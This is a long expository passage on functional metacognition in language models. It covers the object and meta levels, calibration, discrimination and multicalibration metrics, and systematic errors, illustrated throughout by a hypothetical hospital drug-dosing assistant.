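# Functional metacognition in AI systems: how a system can model its own knowledge process and its systematic errors

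## What it means for an AI system to model its own knowledge process

Metacognition is thinking about one's own thinking, such as judging whether one knows something, noticing that an approach has stalled, or deciding to look up a fact instead of trusting memory. An AI system has functional metacognition if it tracks how it reaches its answers and where that process goes wrong, and works out how to respond, whether or not it experiences anything.

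The idea comes from both psychology and computer science. Psychologists have studied metacognition in people since the 1970s. In the late 1980s, computer scientists began working on metareasoning, the problem of how a program with limited time should decide which computations to run. Research on large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots, now draws on both fields. *Metacognition in LLMs*, a survey by Liu, Gani and colleagues (2026), dates the rise of the concept in language model research to 2023 and finds no clear definition of it there.

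Systematic errors, which recur under conditions that could be named in advance, are of more practical interest here than random ones. A system that represented how it produces its answers, under which conditions they are wrong, and why, would have a self-model. It could use this self-model to warn a user, look something up or hand the question to a person. Much of the research labeled metacognition requires much less of a system, often only a number that expresses confidence.

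### How a language model arrives at an answer

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. Software builds an answer one token at a time by picking a token according to those probabilities, adding it to the text and running the network again. What the network computes depends on billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, which developers set in stages. In pretraining, they adjust the weights until the network predicts the next token well across an enormous body of text. In fine-tuning, they continue with a smaller set of examples of the behaviour they want, such as helpful replies to questions. In reinforcement learning, they have the model generate answers, score them, and adjust the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely.

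This procedure does not require the model to store a fact with its source or date. The probabilities also apply to words, and a likely next word may not make a true sentence. Later training may hide any uncertainty the model has. Steyvers and Peters (2025), in *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models*, suggest that fine-tuning to human preferences teaches models to leave out expressions of uncertainty, because people tend to prefer answers without them.

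Most assistants in use consist of more than a neural network. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) divides a system that acts as well as talks into a language model and a harness, which is code that composes the prompts, calls tools such as a search engine and tracks the state of the task. Knowledge about a system's errors could therefore be stored in the model's weights, in the harness, or in a file that the harness reads before each answer.

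A hypothetical assistant, trained on medical text up to a certain date, answers drug-dosing questions on a hospital ward. Its answers are right for most drugs. For some, the authorities changed the recommended dose after that date, and the assistant gives the old dose every time somebody asks, worded as confidently as its correct answers. Errors of this kind are not unusual in real systems.

### Object level and meta level

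The standard vocabulary for a system that monitors itself comes from research on human memory. Nelson and Narens (1990), in *Metamemory*, divided cognitive processes into an object level, which does work such as recalling a name or solving a sum, and a meta level, which monitors and controls that work. Almost thirty years later, Koriat (2019), in *Confidence judgments*, still called their framework influential.

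Information passes in both directions between the meta level and the level below it. The meta level receives information about the lower level's state through monitoring, and starts, continues or stops processes there through control. Nelson and Narens compare the two to a telephone handset, with one end for listening and the other for speaking. Control without monitoring gives the meta level no information about what is happening at the lower level. Nelson and Narens also describe the opposite defect, a spy-like mechanism that has information about the system but cannot change it. A dosing assistant that logs a confidence score but never consults it would have this second defect.

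Their boldest principle is that the meta level contains a dynamic model of the object level, something like a simulation, while the object level has no such model of the meta level. They support this with a 1970 result by Roger Conant and Ross Ashby, who argued that a system can steer a process towards a goal only if it has a model of that process. But "model" there means little more than a dependable mapping from the state of the process to the right response, which a thermostat comes close to having. So a system's ability to regulate itself is poor evidence that it represents its own weaknesses in any detail.

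A student preparing for an exam, an example from Nelson and Narens, needs a richer model. The student sets a standard of mastery and raises it to allow for forgetting before the test. After each attempt at an item, the student judges how well they have learned it. If the judgement falls short of the standard, the student spends more time on the item and may change strategy. To explain the choice of strategy, Nelson and Narens posit a mental library, in effect a small table of the student's own performance, that lists how fast the student expects to learn each kind of item with each strategy.

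This loop can run exactly as designed and still fail if the judgement that feeds it is wrong. In an experiment by Nelson and Leonesio, participants were told to study each item until they were sure they would recall it, but they recalled 49 per cent on the test. Nelson and Narens describe one way such judgements can go wrong. Someone who judges an item straight after studying it may be consulting short-term memory, which still holds the item, while the test will draw on long-term memory. Preliminary results suggested that waiting briefly before judging made the judgement more accurate. This small finding is an example of useful self-knowledge because it links a condition (judging at once) to a cause (the wrong memory store) and a remedy (waiting).

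A system can model its own knowledge process without accurate introspection. Nelson and Narens treat people as imperfect instruments for measuring themselves, and study their distortions as well as their valid output, as an optics specialist might study a telescope. They add that a system can use even a distorted reading of itself to change what it does. The same approach suits language models. A model's report about itself is behaviour to check against its actual record, and it may be useful even if it does not accurately describe the model's internal processes.

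### Lasting knowledge and momentary signals

A warning about a doubtful answer can come from metacognitive knowledge or from metacognitive experiences, a distinction the psychologist John Flavell drew in *Metacognition and Cognitive Monitoring* (1979). Metacognitive knowledge is what a person has learned about thinking and retains over time. Metacognitive experiences are passing states, such as a sense that a text is too hard or that something does not make sense.

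*Monitor-Generate-Verify (MGV)* (Oh and Gobet, 2025), which translates Flavell's theory into an algorithm for language models, sorts the lasting knowledge by its subject: the agent, the task or the strategy. For the dosing assistant, knowledge about the agent would include the date its training text ends. Knowledge about the task would include that guidance for some drug classes changes often. Knowledge about strategies would include that a current formulary, the hospital's official list of drugs and doses, settles questions about dosing.

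The best-known momentary signal is the feeling of knowing, which Nelson and Narens define as a judgement that one knows, or will later remember, something one cannot currently recall. They distinguish it from judgements of how easy an item will be to learn, judgements of how well one has learned it, and confidence in an answer already given. The three forward-looking judgements (all but confidence) do not correlate highly with one another, so people seem to have no single internal measure of what they know. These signals also mislead people systematically. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Metacognition* gives the example of fluency, the ease with which information comes to mind. Fluency often accompanies correct recall, but when people reason in a hurry, the fluency of their own response creates an illusion of correctness.

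Language models have rough counterparts to these signals. Steyvers and Peters mention the probability a model assigns to the tokens of its answer and the consistency of its answers to the same question asked repeatedly. They also note that researchers usually think human confidence rests on a second-order representation, a separate evaluation of the internal states that led to the answer, whereas language models may not form one unless prompted to. A token probability starts as a product of the object level and becomes monitoring when another part of the system reads it.

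The dosing assistant shows why lasting knowledge matters. The old dose was correct for years and appears often in the training text, so the model would likely give it high probability and repeat it on every attempt. These momentary signals would look the same as those for a well-known fact. The assistant could suspect that the dose is out of date only if it knew that doses of this kind change and that its own knowledge ends at a certain date.

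Flavell's account does not fully explain how a system should acquire that knowledge. He held that experiences can add to, delete from or revise metacognitive knowledge, but Oh and Gobet observe that he specified no mechanism by which a failed strategy changes what one believes about that strategy. Their own algorithm places monitoring before the model begins to answer because, they say, language models that begin with poor reasoning seldom recover, which lowers performance by nearly 20 per cent. They ran no experiment, so the idea that earlier monitoring would prevent this loss is a conjecture.

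### What "functional" claims

A functional definition identifies a capacity by what information goes in and what changes as a result. For example, we can establish that a smoke detector detects smoke without asking whether it has any experience of smell. In *Metacognition Should Be the Scientific Framework for Bounded and Effective Self-Governance*, Ji, Grossmann and Karimi (2026) define metacognition functionally, as the capacity to monitor, evaluate, control and adapt one's own activity, and exclude conscious introspection and subjective awareness from its meaning. Liu and colleagues also hold that consciousness is not necessarily a prerequisite for metacognition. Even in people, metacognition can operate without their awareness.

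Some critics object that the word "metacognition" implies that the machine has a human mind. Ji and colleagues reply that they ask only whether information about a system's states, outputs and course of action regulates what the system generates next. That regulation may take place inside the model, in the software around it, or across models, tools and users.

The reply addresses consciousness but not another concern that Liu and colleagues report. Language models learn from human writing, which is full of remarks like "I'm not certain", and a model may reproduce such a remark where a person would have made it. On a functional reading, this can be tested by checking where the remark appears. If it appears where this particular model tends to be wrong, it functions as monitoring, whatever its origin. If it instead appears wherever a human author would have hesitated, it gives the user information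 about human authors rather than about the model.

### Competing definitions

Researchers who accept the functional reading still disagree about what metacognition includes, and the same behaviour can qualify under one definition but not another.

Definitions of functional metacognition differ on whether a system must do anything with its self-assessment. Moran and Whiting (2026), in *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, define it as the capacity to assess one's own capabilities without exercising them, and consider only monitoring. Ji and colleagues count monitoring as metacognitive only when its result is available for later evaluation or control. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, define metacognition as the ability to be aware of one's own uncertainty and to act on it, and they count honestly telling a user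 about the uncertainty as an action. In a system with tools, acting also means deciding when to search and what to trust. The benchmark *MIRROR* (2026) tests both self-assessment and action, at successive levels. At the lowest level, a model estimates how likely it is to answer a question correctly. The next levels test whether that self-knowledge carries over to other domains and to tasks that combine several skills, and the highest tests whether the model acts on it.

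The phrase "without exercising them" is disputed more sharply. When asked whether they can solve a mathematics problem, models trained to reason at length often try to solve it and report how it went. Moran and Whiting treat this as a workaround that bypasses self-knowledge. It could qualify under Ji and colleagues' definition if the outcome of the attempt governs what the system does next. A trial run is good evidence for practical purposes, and there seems little reason to forbid it, but it can miss errors. A dosing assistant that tests itself by attempting the question will produce the superseded dose without difficulty and conclude that it can answer.

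A system's self-assessment must also depend on what the system itself knows. Park, Meyerson and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know*, note that people may report low confidence whenever a question looks hard, regardless of what they know. A model can do the same, and its answers may become more reliable as a result, without any access to its own state of knowledge. Park and colleagues therefore ask a model a factual question and, in a separate conversation, a "meta question" about whether it knows the answer. They then measure how well the second reply separates right answers from wrong ones. Apparent difficulty does not help with the dosing errors, since a question about a revised dose looks exactly like a question about an unrevised one.

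*Decomposing and Steering Functional Metacognition in Large Language Models* (Li, Bai and colleagues, 2026) uses "functional metacognition" in a rather different sense, for internal states that change how a model reasons and that researchers can read from its activations, the numbers passing through the network. One of these states is "self-assessed capability", which the researchers induce by telling the model either that it is a mathematical expert or that it is a small model that often makes mistakes. Such a state may well affect the answer, but it is not an assessment, because the prompt sets it without regard to the model's real record.

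The loosest use of "metacognition" covers any self-correction in which a model drafts an answer, criticises it and writes another. Liu and colleagues object that this often matches the psychological concept only loosely, and they warn against conflating metacognition with simple reflection, although their survey takes a broad view of the field and includes such work. They are right to object, because an instruction to "check your answer" can be the same for every question and requires no information about where the system tends to fail. Ji and colleagues offer a usable test, by which another pass contributes to self-governance if it changes the system's estimate of what remains to be done. Otherwise, the pass is resampling or rewriting.

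### A working definition

A self-model in the full sense has four parts. In the dosing case they would run as follows.

1. How the answer came about: the system recalled the dose from its training, and did not read it in a guideline or calculate it from the patient's weight.
2. Under which conditions that process fails: recall goes wrong for drugs whose guidance changed after the training text ended.
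3. Why it fails: the weights have not changed since training, and the text that shaped them contains the old dose.
4. What would repair it: the system should fetch the current guideline, since asking itself again or reasoning longer from the same memory will return the same number.

None of the AI definitions above requires all four parts, but each serves a purpose that the others cannot. A system that cannot tell recall from retrieval will attach its warning even to answers it has just read in the current guideline. A list of drugs it has gotten wrong covers only those drugs, while knowing the cause of the errors lets it anticipate mistakes about a drug whose guidance the authorities revised last week, or about vaccination schedules. The system also needs to know the cause to choose the right fix. If a dose is wrong because of an arithmetic error, it should use a calculator, since fetching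 the guideline would not correct the arithmetic.

The second part is difficult because the assistant does not know which doses have changed since its training. When it answers, it has to rely on conditions it can recognise, such as the time since its training text ended or the class of drug. A self-model built on these proxies will make the system look up some doses that never changed, but these unnecessary lookups are tolerable on a hospital ward.

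Self-models come in degrees, and a system may have the first two parts without the others. It cannot infer any of the four parts from a single probability. The assistant might be well calibrated, meaning that its stated probabilities match how often its answers are right, and still have no representation of which doses are out of date.

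## Why well-calibrated confidence is not a model of oneself

Most attempts to measure metacognition in language models compare a model's confidence in each answer with whether the answer was right. To see what this comparison can and cannot detect, suppose the dosing assistant answers 1,000 questions. Five hundred concern drugs whose guidance has not changed since its training, and it gets 90% of them right. The other 500 concern drugs whose guidance has changed. It still gets 50% of these right, because some revisions did not change the dose in question. In all, 700 answers are right. A list of revised guidelines shows which drugs are affected but does not give the new doses.

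Three hypothetical reporters answer questions about drugs and attach a probability to each answer. Reporter A gives 70% for every answer. Reporter B gives 90% for drugs whose guidance has stayed the same and 50% for drugs whose guidance has changed. Reporter C gives the same numbers as B, but also represents why the second number is lower, which is that those answers come from text that predates the change.

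### Calibration and its error

A confidence score is calibrated if, among all the answers that receive a probability $p$, a fraction $p$ is right. Detommaso, Bertran and colleagues (2024), in *Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs*, write $f(X)$ for the confidence placed in an answer $X$, and $Y=1$ if the answer is right. Calibration then requires, for every value of $p$ that the score takes,

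$$P(Y=1 \mid f(X)=p)=p.$$

They describe calibration as a minimal consistency condition. It only requires each score to be correct on average over all the answers that share it. Ideally, a score would give the correct probability for each question, but nobody can learn that for every text a model might be given, and such a probability may not even make sense, because a particular answer is either right or wrong.

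The usual measure of departure from it is expected calibration error (ECE). An evaluator sorts $N$ answers into $K$ bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and weights each gap by the number of answers $n_k$ in the bin:

$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{n_k}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(k)-\mathrm{conf}(k)\bigr|.$$

Reporter A gives every answer 70% confidence, and 70% of its answers are correct, so its expected calibration error (ECE) is zero. A fixed label reading "70%" would give the hospital the same information. Reporter B's answers fall into two bins, and confidence matches accuracy in each, so its ECE is also zero. ECE therefore cannot show whether a reporter identifies risky questions or only reports its average accuracy.

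### Telling right answers from wrong ones

Reporter A lacks discrimination. The most common measure of it is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve shows, for every possible confidence cutoff, the share of right answers above the cutoff against the share of wrong answers above it. The area under it equals the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half:

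$$\mathrm{AUROC}=P(c_{\text{right}}>c_{\text{wrong}})+\tfrac{1}{2}P(c_{\text{right}}=c_{\text{wrong}}).$$

For Reporter A every pair is a tie, so its AUROC is 0.5, the same as chance. Reporter B gives 90% to 450 of the 700 right answers and 50% to 250 of the 300 wrong ones. The right answer has the higher score in about 54% of pairs and ties in about 40%, so Reporter B's AUROC is about 0.74.

AUROC depends only on the order of the confidence scores, not their level. In *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI*, Servajean and Servajean (2026) give the extreme case of someone who reports 100% confidence in every right answer and 99% in every wrong one. Discrimination is perfect, but anyone who took the 99% literally would be badly misled. Milder versions occur in practice. For example, Steyvers and Peters show that GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, had an AUROC of 0.778 on multiple-choice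 questions but was still overconfident.

The Brier score responds to both properties. It is the mean squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, with $y_i$ equal to 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so lower is better:

$$\mathrm{Brier}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(f_i-y_i)^2.$$

Detommaso and colleagues explain that the Brier score splits exactly into a squared calibration error and the variation in outcomes that remains among answers with the same score. Both reporters have no calibration error, so their Brier scores equal the remaining variation. For Reporter A, this is $0.7\times0.3=0.21$. For Reporter B, it is the average of $0.9\times0.1$ and $0.5\times0.5$, or 0.17. A reader who sees only the total cannot tell how much comes from each part, and the model with the lower Brier score may be the worse calibrated of two.

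Poor calibration is much easier to repair than confidence that doesn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (Cacioli, 2026) describes a hypothetical model that reports 95% whenever it is right and 60% whenever it is wrong. Its calibration error is worse than that of a model that always reports 90% and is right 90% of the time, but its confidence is far more useful. Given a set of graded answers, a procedure called histogram binning could replace the 95% with 100% and the 60% with 0%, which would make the scores perfect. The same procedure would leave the constant 90% unchanged.

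### When conditions change

So far, knowing the cause of the errors has not helped Reporter C. Reporter C gives the same numbers as Reporter B, so every measure computed from those numbers must be the same for both. The three reporters' results differ only when circumstances change.

Suppose first that the hospital starts to ask mostly about revised drugs, so that only 20% of questions concern stable ones. Accuracy falls to 58%. Reporter A is now overconfident by 12 points, although the assistant has not become worse at any kind of question. Reporters B and C stay calibrated because each of their figures applies to one kind of question and stays accurate when the mix changes.

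Suppose the mix is the original one again, but the hospital now gives the assistant the current guideline before each question. Accuracy on the revised drugs rises to 90%. Reporter B still gives 50% for those drugs because that is the accuracy in the past record. Reporter C can infer that the cause of the low accuracy is gone and that these questions should now resemble the rest, so it gives 90% for every question.

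| Situation | Reporter | Stated confidence (stable / changed) | ECE | AUROC | Brier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original mix, 70% right | A | 70% / 70% | 0 | 0.50 | 0.21 |
| | B and C | 90% / 50% | 0 | 0.74 | 0.17 |
| 20/80 mix, 58% right | A | 70% / 70% | 0.12 | 0.50 | 0.26 |
| | B and C | 90% / 50% | 0 | 0.63 | 0.22 |
| Guidance supplied, 90% right | A | 70% / 70% | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.13 |
| | B | 90% / 50% | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.17 |
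| | C | 90% / 90% | 0 | 0.50 | 0.09 |

The last three rows show that once the assistant has the guidance, Reporter B has a worse Brier score than Reporter A, which never distinguished the drugs. A detailed record that is out of date can do more harm than a crude average. Reporter C has an AUROC of 0.5, the same as the label on the screen, although it has lost no self-knowledge. The known difference between the two kinds of question has disappeared, so its confidence has nothing to separate. A low AUROC can therefore mean either that a system cannot detect its weaknesses or that somebody has fixed the ones it could detect.

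Reporter B would also recover, given enough graded answers under the new arrangement, but Reporter C can adjust before anyone has collected them. Its adjustment assumes that the revised drugs differed from the others only in having outdated guidance. If they were also harder for some other reason, 90% would be too high.

### Discrimination relative to ability

AUROC in the table fell from 0.74 to 0.63 when the mix of questions changed, even though the reporter stayed the same. Psychologists know a related problem well. A person tends to look more self-aware on an easy task than on a hard one, as Fleming and Lau (2014) point out in *How to measure metacognition*. In the extreme case, someone who guesses at random between two options cannot tell which guesses were right, however good their metacognition.

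The standard correction comes from signal detection theory, which models how an observer separates two kinds of stimulus, S1 and S2, on noisy evidence. Sensitivity on the task itself is

$$d'=z(H)-z(F),$$

where $H$ is the proportion of S2 stimuli that the observer correctly calls S2, $F$ is the proportion of S1 stimuli wrongly called S2, and $z$ converts a proportion into standard deviations on a normal curve. An observer with $H=0.84$ and $F=0.16$ has a $d'$ of about 2. Meta-$d'$ comes from the confidence ratings. It is the $d'$ that an ideal observer, one who used all the available evidence when rating confidence, would need in order to produce the ratings actually observed. Because the two quantities share a unit, their ratio measures metacognitive efficiency:

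$$M\text{-ratio}=\frac{\text{meta-}d'}{d'}.$$

A value of 0.7 means that 30% of the evidence available for the decision went missing from the confidence judgement.

Servajean and Servajean applied this to three language models: GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Mistral-Medium-2508. The models judged whether a sentence was positive or negative, whether it came from speech or writing, and whether someone had deleted a "the" from it, and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. Each estimate used 10,000 or 20,000 trials. M-ratios ranged from about 0.65 to 0.90, all below the ideal. For GPT-5 and DeepSeek, the M-ratio did not differ significantly between tasks, but AUROC did, and across all the models and tasks AUROC rose and fell with $d'$. An evaluator using only AUROC might have concluded that these models had better metacognition on some tasks, when they were mostly better at the tasks themselves.

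The two measures can even rank results in opposite orders. Mistral judging speech against writing had a higher M-ratio but a lower AUROC than DeepSeek judging sentiment. The researchers chose this comparison to illustrate the disagreement, and it changes both the model and the task. Between models on the same task, AUROC and M-ratio mostly agreed.

A better-known claim of this kind has not held up. An early version of Cacioli's paper reported that AUROC and the M-ratio ranked language models in opposite orders on factual questions. The July 2026 revision drops the M-ratio because computing $d'$ requires a choice between two stimuli, which open-ended questions don't offer. An evaluator who applies the formula anyway computes both $d'$ and meta-$d'$ from the same table of confidence against correctness, so their ratio is near 1 by construction. Any remaining differences in the ratio reflect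 the shape of the confidence distributions.

In place of the M-ratio, Cacioli uses the share of uncertainty about correctness that confidence removes:

$$\text{meta-}I_{2r}=\frac{I(\text{correct};\text{confidence})}{H(\text{correct})}.$$

Here $H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty, and $I$ is mutual information, which measures how much learning the confidence score reduces that uncertainty. On the original mix, Reporter A would get 0 and Reporter B about 0.17. Across 224,000 trials with four small open models, using token probabilities as the confidence signal, values on the TriviaQA quiz dataset ranged from 0.15 to 0.30. AUROC ranked the models in the same order on this sample.

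The order did affect how much accuracy improved when less confident answers were discarded. Gemma-2 was the most accurate model on TriviaQA, at 62.7%, but its confidence was the least informative. Keeping only the most confident half of each model's answers raised Gemma-2's accuracy by 17 points. It raised the accuracy of the base version of Llama-3, the least accurate model at 47.8%, by 26 points.

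The revision also corrected grading errors, which affect all of these metrics. The automatic grader had missed 53% of one model's correct answers and 26% of another's, largely because it failed to recognize right answers inside longer sentences. With corrected grades, Mistral's accuracy rose by 13 points, and its confidence fell from the most informative of the four models to third. An earlier finding that more accurate models had less informative confidence no longer held.

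The M-ratio is still a reasonable default for tasks with a genuine two-way choice. *Metacognitive Information Theory* notes that it still depends somewhat on task performance, an influence it was meant to remove, but *A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition* found no alternative that clearly outperformed it. A more basic limit for the question of self-models is that a low ratio shows that information has been lost without showing where. Fleming and Lau observe that meta-$d'$ cannot separate different causes of poor efficiency, such as noise in the evidence behind a confidence rating and a shifting standard for what counts as "confident".

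### How the scale shapes the score

Confidence scores also depend on how an evaluator asks for them. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, asked six models for answers with a confidence from 0 to 100. The models barely used the scale, and the three most frequent values made up 78% to 92% of each model's reports. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave exactly 100 in 68% of cases and was right in only 79% of those. GPT-5.2 most often gave 95 and was right 85% of the time when it did.

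Dai and Wang then changed the confidence scale from 0–100 to 0–20, which raised the M-ratio for every model tested. GPT-5.2 rose from 0.92 to 0.95, and the open model LLaMA-4-Maverick from 0.82 to 0.89. When they raised the bottom of the scale to 60, the models' answers clustered near the top of the new range. On an unusual range of 3 to 38, one model put 21% of its reports well outside the permitted limits.

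Cacioli's objection applies to these M-ratios because the tasks were multiple-choice questions and mathematics problems, and Dai and Wang compute $d'$ from the same table of confidence against correctness as meta-$d'$. This makes the advantage of the 0–20 scale less certain. The finding that stated confidences cluster on round numbers comes from counting them, so it does not depend on the disputed formula. It suggests that stated confidence partly reflects a habit of writing 95 or 100.

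Token probabilities avoid round numbers, but researchers must choose how to measure them. Kim and Kang (2026) kept the request for stated confidence fixed and varied three of these choices: which answer string they scored, how they combined the probabilities of its tokens, and what text came before it. How stated confidence compared with token probability depended on these choices, which researchers seldom specify.

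### Weaknesses that an average conceals

Reporter A is 20 points underconfident about stable drugs and 20 points overconfident about the revised ones, and these errors cancel to give perfect calibration overall. Detommaso and colleagues expect similar errors in general-purpose chatbots, where a score that is perfectly calibrated overall could be too high for citations to the mathematical literature and too low for the capitals of US states.

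*The Metacognitive Probe* (Oliveira, 2026) tested eight models on 24 questions, each answered with a confidence from 1 to 10. Gemini 2.5 Flash's confidence tracked its accuracy best, scoring 88 out of 100. On a separate set of 12 factual questions, it had the lowest score of the eight, 41. It reported 100% confidence on eleven answers and 95% on the other, but the grader marked four wrong. A hospital that sent answers to a human whenever confidence fell below 80% would have sent none of those four.

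The 47-point gap is less reliable than it looks. Oliveira's scoring deducts points for confidence that barely varies, and the two tasks use different formulas. On the 12 questions alone, without the deductions, Flash trails Claude Sonnet 4.6 by 28 points. One of the four answers marked wrong named the right three Nobel laureates and failed only because it included a middle initial. The two sets also used different confidence scales, and Dai and Wang's evidence suggests that this alone could change how a model reports its confidence. Oliveira calls the whole instrument exploratory, and twelve questions are few, but they are enough to show that good behaviour on one set of questions need not carry over to another.

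Larger samples also show unevenness. *The Metacognitive Profile Atlas* (2026) computed AUROC by subject for 33 models on the exam-style benchmark MMLU. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.77 overall, with 0.84 in applied subjects and 0.64 in science. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.89 in applied subjects and 0.69 in social ones. In Cacioli's data, all four models' confidence was least informative in science and technology.

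Sorting questions by subject helps only if the errors vary by subject. *Discovery of Hidden Miscalibration Regimes* (2026) starts without named categories. It uses embeddings, the numerical representations a model computes for its inputs, to find regions of overconfidence and underconfidence that aggregate measures miss. The method finds miscalibration that nobody thought to look for, but someone still has to work out what the questions in each region have in common.

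### Calibration within subgroups

Multicalibration turns this concern into a formal requirement, and it is the closest thing in statistics to a self-model. An evaluator chooses groups of questions that may overlap, so one question might belong to "medicine", "needs arithmetic" and "asks about a recent event". The confidence score must then be calibrated within every group.

For a group $g$ and a confidence level $p$, let $\Delta_{p,g}$ be the average of $Y-f(X)$ over answers in the group with that confidence. Detommaso and colleagues average the square of this bias over the confidence levels that occur in the group, and call a score $\alpha$-approximately multicalibrated if

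$$\mathbb{E}_p\!\left[\Delta_{p,g}^2 \mid g\right]<\frac{\alpha}{P(g)}\quad\text{for every group } g.$$

When the groups are stable and revised drugs, Reporter A has a squared bias of 0.04 in each, and Reporter B has none. The right-hand side allows more bias as a group becomes rarer. With $\alpha=0.001$, confidence could be off by about 4 percentage points throughout a group containing half the questions, but by more than 30 points in a group containing 1% of them. The guarantee would therefore do little to limit bias on questions about a rarely prescribed drug.

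The correction algorithm finds the combination of group and confidence level with the largest bias, weighted by how often it occurs, shifts the scores there by the amount of the bias, and repeats until the condition holds. Detommaso and colleagues cite a proof that it stops after a limited number of rounds. To obtain the groups, they either cluster similar prompts or have the language model answer yes-or-no questions about each prompt. The model thus helps to describe the groups, but the information about how reliable it is in each group comes from graded answers.

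This covers the second part of a self-model, the conditions under which answers fail, but only those conditions that somebody has included. *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models* (2026) gives medicine as an example of a useful group, where users could trust the predictions on average. All 1,000 dosing questions fall in that group, and Reporter A is perfectly calibrated on it.

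A multicalibrated score would also rise to 90%, as Reporter C's does, if "revised drug, current guideline supplied" were one of its groups. But someone would first have to think of that group and grade enough answers in it, and multicalibration's guarantee applies to the population of questions those answers came from. A hospital that supplies guidelines for the first time has no such answers, and neither does one that switches to a calculator or a different search tool. Reporter C can make a prediction in each case because it represents what the errors depend on. A table of group corrections also doesn't show whether to fetch a guideline or check the arithmetic.

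### Agreement with internal uncertainty

Faithful calibration is a different property with a confusingly similar name. Ordinary calibration compares stated confidence with the facts. Faithful calibration compares it with the model's own internal confidence, usually estimated from how often the model contradicts itself when asked the same thing repeatedly. *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?* (2024) defines the faithfulness of a response with $n$ assertions as

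$$F=1-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl|\mathrm{dec}(A_i)-\mathrm{conf}(A_i)\bigr|,$$

where $\mathrm{conf}$ is the internal confidence in an assertion and $\mathrm{dec}$ is its decisiveness, the probability a reader would infer from the wording alone. "The dose is 10 mg" has high decisiveness and "it may be 10 mg" has less.

Most models have high internal confidence in most of what they write, so a model that always sounded certain could score high on average without adjusting its wording. To prevent this, researchers average the score evenly over levels of internal confidence. Yona and colleagues found that current models score 0.5 to 0.7 on this adjusted measure. *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (2026), which trains models to do better, gives 0.5 as the baseline for wording unrelated to internal confidence. That is correct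 for a model that always sounds certain, but by the formula, a model that attached the same moderate hedge to everything would score about 0.75 if all confidence levels occurred equally often. A middling score is therefore weak evidence that a model's wording tracks its internal confidence.

The dosing assistant could be perfectly faithful and still be regularly wrong. Its internal confidence in an outdated dose is near 1, so firm wording matches it. Reporter B's 50% would lower the faithfulness score to 0.5 on the same question, although it is the better guide for the ward. In the 2024 paper's terms, a warning about a dose the model gives consistently is "unnecessary hedging".

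Faithfulness is still useful because without it users cannot learn about even the uncertainty a model does have. But a system with a self-model will sometimes have reason to distrust an answer that all its internal signals support. Under a strict faithfulness requirement, its warning would count as an error unless the measure of internal confidence included this self-knowledge.

### Where a calibrated number is enough

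The practical case for calibration is still strong. An evaluator needs only a model's answers, its stated probabilities and an answer key, and so can test a commercial model without access to its internals. Histogram binning can correct a miscalibrated score without retraining the model, and Detommaso and colleagues show that, apart from a small rounding error, this never makes the Brier score worse. Nobody has a comparably simple test for whether a system represents the causes of its errors.

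Many decisions also need only the confidence number. If conditions are steady and the only choice is whether to accept an answer or have a pharmacist check it, the hospital can apply a cutoff to that number. With a cutoff of 80%, Reporters B and C would send the pharmacist the same 500 answers, which include 250 of the 300 errors. Discrimination matters here as much as calibration, since Reporter A's constant 70% would send all 1,000 answers.

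A system that knows why it makes an error also needs to know how often it makes it. A system that could correctly explain why its doses go out of date, but put the chance of error at 5% when it was 50%, would be dangerous on a ward. Like Reporter B, Reporter C gets its 50% figure from a count of past answers. When the guideline arrives, Reporter C takes its new figure of 90% from the count for stable drugs.

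## The systematic errors a self-model has to cover

Reporter C represented one cause of error, the age of the training text. A real assistant errs for many reasons and could not store a complete list of them. *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition* (2026) gives an informal argument for this. Suppose a system has $n$ bits of storage and its knowledge takes up $m$ of them. A complete description of the limits of its knowledge would have to fit in the remaining $n-m$ bits but cover all $n$, because the description is itself part of what the system knows. A shorter description can still be useful if one rule covers many errors, as "doses that changed after the training text ended" does, but there is no such rule for errors that share no condition.

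### Why asking again is not enough

Random errors are fairly easy to detect. Software picks each token by chance, so a model can answer the same question differently each time. Suppose the dosing assistant gives the right dose for one drug on 70% of attempts and various wrong doses on the rest. If a nurse asks five times, the answers will disagree in about five cases out of six, which is a warning. Taking the most common answer also helps, because the right dose gets an outright majority in 84% of sets of five and 98% of sets of 25.

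If the guidance for a drug has been revised and the assistant gives the old dose on 97% of attempts, all five answers will be the old dose 86% of the time, and the majority will almost always be wrong. More attempts do not help, because the majority settles on the answer the model is most likely to give, whether or not it is true.

A systematic error can produce a different wrong answer each time. If someone asks for the page number of a passage in an obscure guideline, a model may invent a new number on every attempt. This error is systematic because it recurs whenever the source is obscure. Resampling would expose it, but resampling misses systematic errors that produce the same wrong answer each time.

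The survey by Liu and colleagues cites a finding by Simhi and colleagues that many models give false answers with high certainty across many tasks. It also cites evidence that models trained to reason at length can reinforce an error while reflecting on it. A model's stated confidence may not reveal these errors if it only reflects how consistent the model's outputs are.

The six kinds of error below all depend on conditions that a system could in principle learn to recognise. (A model can also misjudge its overall ability, but that is a single wrong average.)

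### Knowledge that ends earlier than the model's claims

A system can foresee errors like the superseded dose only if its self-model includes when its knowledge ends. Finance offers a good test of this. Analysts check a forecasting method by running it on past periods, which works only if the forecaster doesn't already know the outcomes. When the forecaster is a language model, some analysts therefore ask it what it knows, or tell it to answer as if on an earlier date.

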